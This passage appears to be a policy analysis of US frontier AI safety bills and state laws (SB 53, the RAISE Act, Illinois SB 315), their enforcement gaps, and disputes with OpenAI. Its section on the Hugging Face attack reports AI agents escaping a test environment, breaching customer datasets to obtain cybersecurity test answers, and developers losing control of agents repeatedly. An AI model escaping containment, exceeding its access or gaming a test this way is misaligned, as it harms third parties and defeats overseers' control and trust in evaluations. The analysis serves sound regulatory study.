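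The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders without waiting for implementing rules. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that these orders could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Federal authorities could restrict a frontier model on those grounds only through these orders, so officials could no longer use ad hoc export letters to deal with such a risk.

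The July version also barred states from imposing certain duties on frontier developers, which its sponsors intended to cover California's SB 53 and similar laws. If that bar had taken effect immediately, it could have removed existing state duties a year before the federal framework duty replaced them. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had made a similar objection to the earlier discussion draft. According to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, it complained that the draft would override the states in favour of federal frameworks "that do not yet exist".

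Trahan's November revision made the federal rules a minimum that states can exceed. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it also added coverage of risks from AI that can build its own more capable successors. Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined the revision.

### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

The other two bills would give the government more power but depend more on the government being ready. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the government could limit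 how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

Most of this would not take effect for 18 months, except the Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt, which would apply almost immediately. Over those 18 months, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow 32-fold at the pace METR recently measured, or six- to eightfold at the slower long-run rate. The first federal standards would therefore cover models much more capable than those Congress had in mind.

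It makes sense to start the halting power first because it needs no technical standard. But the Secretary has to know that a model is dangerous before stopping it. If the evaluators arrive with the rest of the measures, the government will have had the power to halt models for well over a year without its own staff inside the companies to warn it. The drafters could bring forward the evaluators' right of entry and incident reporting, since neither requires a prior decision about what counts as safe. They could also bring forward the draft's rule making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, since courts can apply it without an agency.

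This can still be changed. When the sponsors published an outline on 19 November, Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a "major AI safety package", according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. The Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already operates, despite what the June executive order ruled out.

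The order in which duties and implementing rules take effect matters most under licensing, because a ban on unapproved releases blocks even safe models until the regulator can grant approval. A temporary rule could avoid this by letting a developer release a model 60 days after filing its test results unless the regulator objects. The regulator would need enough staff to read the results in time, but not a finished licensing system.

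Testing capacity is a problem for all three bills. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a similar OpenAI plan, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would check models before release. It concludes that such a requirement binds only "in proportion to" the centre's capacity. It also suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors. That favours the SAFE AI Act's evaluators over the private verifiers in the other two bills, at least for the first few years. The government would have to compete with developers for staff, but so would private verifiers.

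### The White House accord

While Congress considers these bills, the federal government is relying on voluntary commitments. President Trump and leading AI companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. A task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the work. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risks and asked one official, Emil Michael, to set up ways of reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

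Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. This timetable is far quicker than that of any of the bills, under which the first outside audits or verification would be at least a year away.

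The accord is weak because no statute makes a company keep its promise. The FTC can sometimes treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, but it would have to show that the company misled consumers, and an administration that negotiated the accord may prefer to renegotiate it rather than enforce it. The companies can also withdraw from the accord, whereas Meta still had to comply with the AI Act after refusing to sign the EU's code.

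The timetable has its own small gap, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The auditors can still start work. Several of these companies already publish safety frameworks, so an auditor can check in January whether a company tested its last model as it had promised in its framework.

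## Frontier AI laws that work from their own text

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A developer that breaks the promises in its framework can be fined up to $1 million, whereas breaking a promise under the White House accord carries no statutory penalty. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose nearly the same duties from 1 January 2027. Most duties under Illinois's SB 315 start in 2027, with frameworks and yearly outside audits added in 2028.

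The main duties in these laws apply without implementing rules, so each developer decides for itself what counts as a good safety test instead of waiting for an agency to define one. This avoids a rulemaking gap, but it also lets a developer set a weak standard. California's first year offers some evidence on how much this matters, nearly all of it about OpenAI.

### Who must comply

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, explains that New York adopted California's definitions when it amended its law in 2026. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates. Companies that only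 use or build on someone else's model have no duties under the law.

No one needs an implementing rule to apply the revenue and computation thresholds. A regulator can find a company's revenue in its accounts, but developers seldom publish how much computation they used to train a model. A developer that trains an equally capable model with computation below the threshold also avoids the duties for that model, however dangerous it is.

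Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model and report serious incidents, but the fines for breaking these duties apply only to large developers. A small developer that hides an incident therefore can't be fined under this law.

### What California can check

A framework must explain how the developer manages "catastrophic" risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

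Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states require identical frameworks. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists ten subjects that a framework must cover "in detail", including how the developer sets danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, decides whether to release a model and protects it from theft.

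The table goes through SB 53's main duties for a large developer.

| Duty | What a regulator can check from the text alone | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a framework | Whether it is on the company's website and covers all ten subjects | Whether its thresholds and safeguards are good enough |
| Follow the framework | Whether the company did what it promised | What a vague promise required |
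| Review the framework yearly and publish major changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The dates, and whether the company gave reasons | Whether the reasons are good |
| Publish a report with each new model | Whether it came out by the release date with every listed item | How much detail a summary of the risks needs |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Whether they arrived on schedule | How thorough the assessments were |
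| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Whether a report arrived within 15 days of the discovery | Whether there were incidents the company missed or hid |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Whether the company's records contradict its statements | Whether an error was reasonable |

An official could check online whether a company has published its framework and reports, but would need internal records or an employee who speaks up to find out whether the company followed the framework. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* notes that SB 53 protects whistleblowers. Without that protection, the duty to follow the framework would be much harder to enforce.

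Developers may also redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can read it later.

The good-faith exception covers only false statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. It does not excuse a missing report or a failure to follow the framework. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every model for whether it could help someone make biological weapons, and a manager wrongly but reasonably believes that the team has run the test. The exception could protect the developer's public statement that it ran the test, but the developer would still have violated its framework.

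A developer would also struggle to argue that it lacked fair notice of what its framework required, because it chose the words itself.

### An attack outside the definition

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California later alleged in a lawsuit that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The agents got into five customer datasets. Hugging Face's investigation suggested that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

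SB 53 did not cover the attack, Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It has four categories:

1. Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes a reality and causes harm.
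3. The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three categories. The fourth is a closer call. A regulator could argue that the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an escape. OpenAI could reply that breaking through a barrier is not deception, or that stealing test answers does not show a greater risk of mass casualties.

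State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that narrowing the law had been a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. OpenAI had also opposed SB 53, but a month after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

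The duty began on time, but the first major incident fell outside it. Implementing rules could have solved this problem by widening the definition, but California gave the agency in charge no broad rulemaking power, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, so only the legislature can widen it. This is a drawback of putting everything in the statute.

The attack also exposed a weakness in the 15-day deadline, which runs from the day the developer discovers an incident. OpenAI has told the state that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face reported it. A developer with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents and so has less to report. SB 53 holds developers only to the monitoring they choose to promise in their frameworks.

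### Two complaints about OpenAI

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first public allegation under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop models with that rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

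OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It had clarified this in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgment.

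The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks alone. It added that OpenAI should have clarified unclear wording before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

No court has ruled on the dispute, and it is hard to predict how one would. In contract cases, judges often read unclear wording against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI. But courts may also excuse a reasonable reading of an unclear duty, as the Supreme Court did in *Safeco*. A legislature could settle the point by requiring developers to follow the stricter reasonable reading of their own frameworks until they publish clearer versions.

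The second complaint came in September and is simpler. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for the four dangers in the EU's code, including harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to give the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger.

According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then published no tiers for its next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI did publish assessments under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the highest possible rating for cyberattacks. The Midas Project pointed out that the older policy includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had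 just illustrated.

OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

That reply is weaker than the one in February. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the risk assessments its framework calls for, including the results. OpenAI should therefore have summarised any tiers it assigned privately, and if it assigned none, it did not do what the new document promised. It might argue that its cyber and weapons assessments gave the public the same information under another name, and that harmful manipulation is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Neither argument works for loss of control, which the law lists as a catastrophic risk and which OpenAI does not assess under the older policy.

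OpenAI's best defence may be that the older policy is its legal framework and the newer document only describes it. A company should not be able to choose which document applies after a complaint. California could prevent this by requiring each developer to name one document as its legal framework.

### What the attorney general did

Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek fines under SB 53. After the February complaint, Bonta's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The office opened a formal inquiry after the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

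On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. The cover of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards.

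OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. Bonta also accuses the company of refusing to detail the rest. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him on the technical reports and stronger safeguards OpenAI has produced since July.

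The state is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is less than the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. A court could reach a far higher figure by counting violations differently, for example by the number of customers OpenAI misled.

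Bonta probably used the older laws mainly for reasons other than money. They let him ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its testing and give up profits, whereas SB 53 provides for fines. They also have no list of qualifying incidents, so they can cover the attack even though it fell outside SB 53's definition. The unfair competition law covers "unlawful" practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 could still support the case. Among other things, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which SB 53 forbids when the policy is part of the published framework.

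The attorney general does not appear to have sought a fine under SB 53 itself in its first 11 months. That may reflect caution about a new law or unannounced investigations. Outsiders cannot use the number of incident reports as a guide either, because the reports are confidential and California does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027.

### New York makes its rules optional

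New York took longer to reach much the same text. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" and had already agreed on changes with the legislature. That version would have taken effect 90 days after signing. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, moved the effective date to 1 January 2027.

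The first version of the RAISE Act required a "safety and security protocol" that partly overlapped with California's framework, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. It also banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act replaces the protocol with the ten-subject framework, which gives developers a clearer list of tasks. But it also drops the ban, which was the Act's only duty concerning whether a model was safe to release. New York could have kept a narrower ban, such as one on releasing a model that fails the developer's own safety threshold.

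New York is stricter than California about reporting incidents. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of deciding that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. Without the second trigger, a developer could delay its report by delaying its decision. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. But New York defines an incident the same way California does, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might still go unreported.

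The Act creates an office called DIGIT in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it write rules "as needed". The office had little time to prepare.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the amendments |
| 21 September 2026 | Hochul announces DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director |
| 10 November 2026 | DIGIT opens its registration portal |
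| 17 November 2026 | Attorney General Letitia James announces a unit to enforce the Act |
| 1 January 2027 | The duties begin, and large developers must have registered |
| 1 January 2028 | DIGIT starts producing annual reports on incidents |

Gilman previously ran compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general's unit, ASSET, was still hiring in mid-November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Attorney General Letitia James can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

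DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rules yet, but developers can meet most of their duties without them, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident. Registration does depend on DIGIT, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement in the form DIGIT prescribes and paying its share of the office's costs. As under the FRONTIER Act, a missing form could have halted lawful work, but DIGIT opened the portal 52 days before the deadline.

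The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with at least $500 million in revenue. The register is useful mainly because DIGIT must publish the names of the companies that file. There are only a few frontier developers, so anyone can see if a well-known one is missing and ask why.

Other rules would be useful, but the Act does not depend on them. DIGIT may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's, but until it does, they report to New York. DIGIT may also consider additional reporting requirements, which could let it cover near misses without new legislation. A developer might challenge such a rule as an attempt to rewrite the statutory definition.

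A disadvantage of optional rules for the public is that a safety group would have little chance of persuading a court to make DIGIT write them, because the Act permits DIGIT to write rules but does not require it to or set a deadline. DIGIT can also agree to receive a developer's summaries of internal risks less often than every three months. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that clients consider asking for this, so a busy office could gradually weaken the duty by agreeing to individual requests.

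Both states' laws also face a federal threat. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks California's and New York's could be prime targets. Finished implementing rules would not protect the laws from such a challenge.

### What an auditor in Illinois would measure

Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly audit by an outside auditor, who can look at records that the public never sees. The audit is a more important addition than the law's framework requirement, because California already requires large developers to have a framework. But auditors normally measure a company against a standard, and the industry has no generally accepted standard for the safety of frontier models.

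An auditor can still use the developer's own framework. Accountants do similar work when they check a company's data security claims, but their professional standards require criteria that are relevant, objective, measurable and complete. Many AI safety promises would not meet those requirements. The table uses four invented promises.

| Promise in the framework | What an auditor can establish |
| --- | --- |
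| To run a named weapons test on every model before release | Whether the test took place in time and what the result was |
| To give each model a risk tier | Whether staff recorded a tier, and on what evidence |
| To apply safeguards appropriate to the tier | Which safeguards existed, but not whether they were appropriate |
| To have senior staff approve each release | Whether they approved it, but not whether they should have |

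An audit of this kind could have settled much of the September dispute about OpenAI. An auditor with access to the company's files would have known within a day whether anyone had assigned the missing tiers. The February dispute would have been harder to settle, because the auditor would first have had to decide what the framework meant.

Several documents could serve as a second yardstick until a proper standard exists. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, would let an auditor check that a company has suitable procedures, though not that a particular model is safe. The EU's code addresses the subject more directly. The minimum standards for internal controls due in January 2027 under the White House accord might also help, if they are detailed enough.

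Illinois could ask auditors to give a yes-or-no answer, with reasons, on whether a developer followed its framework, and to describe how that framework differs from the EU's code and other large developers' frameworks. The comparison would not need a pass mark, but it would expose a weak framework to regulators, investors and the press.

A proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Auditors have reasons to be lenient with the companies that pay them, and licensing would give the state some control over quality. But audits could not begin until the state issued the first licence, as under the FRONTIER Act.

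### Whether developers can set themselves a low bar

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's requirements as a very low floor, since a company must only adopt a safety plan of its choice, tell the truth about it and change it when necessary. These requirements could reward weak plans.

Developer A promises in its framework to run a named test for help with biological weapons, and to withhold any model that scores above 20% until an outside evaluator has approved its safeguards. Developer B promises to assess biological risks by suitable methods and apply proportionate safeguards. Both then release models that score 25% on the test, without asking an outside evaluator. Developer A has broken its framework and could be fined $1 million, while Developer B has probably kept its promise, so lawyers for both companies will recommend B's wording next time.

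The laws partly address this by requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer defines its thresholds and uses outside evaluators. New York's attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". Developer B's single sentence would not comply. But B could add ten pages about its committees and procedures without committing to any number, and a judge would have to decide whether that was detailed enough. DIGIT could help by using its optional power to specify the minimum detail.

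Publicity is a better check on frontier developers than it was on employers in New York City. The September complaint rested on public documents, so a small non-profit could compare OpenAI's promises with its reports without a subpoena. But the complaint was possible only because OpenAI had promised something as specific as a tier from one to three. Publicity can embarrass a company into keeping a clear promise, though it gives the company little reason to make one. It also did not stop OpenAI from facing a second complaint seven months after the first.

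Liability for false statements is more useful when a company advertises its safety, as most frontier developers do. To reassure customers, a company has to make definite claims, which can be false. It can avoid this liability by claiming less, but then it loses the commercial benefit of appearing safe. Misleading claims are also central to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, although Bonta sued under an older law.

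Audits can uncover a broken promise that no outsider would have noticed. But an auditor who checks a company only against its own framework would give Developer B a clean report. Of the three replies to the objection, audits therefore depend most on an outside standard, even a rough one.

The objection is correct that these laws do not ensure that a developer's plan is adequate, but they make the plan binding from the first day, which neither a late rule nor a voluntary promise can do. A legislature could raise the minimum standard without waiting for an agency by naming a few tests that every framework must include, much as the default terms for the Model Testing Act would.

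A developer that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could weaken a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that would have failed the old threshold, and wait until 31 March to tell the public. The law should also require developers to publish a change before they release any model that relies on it.
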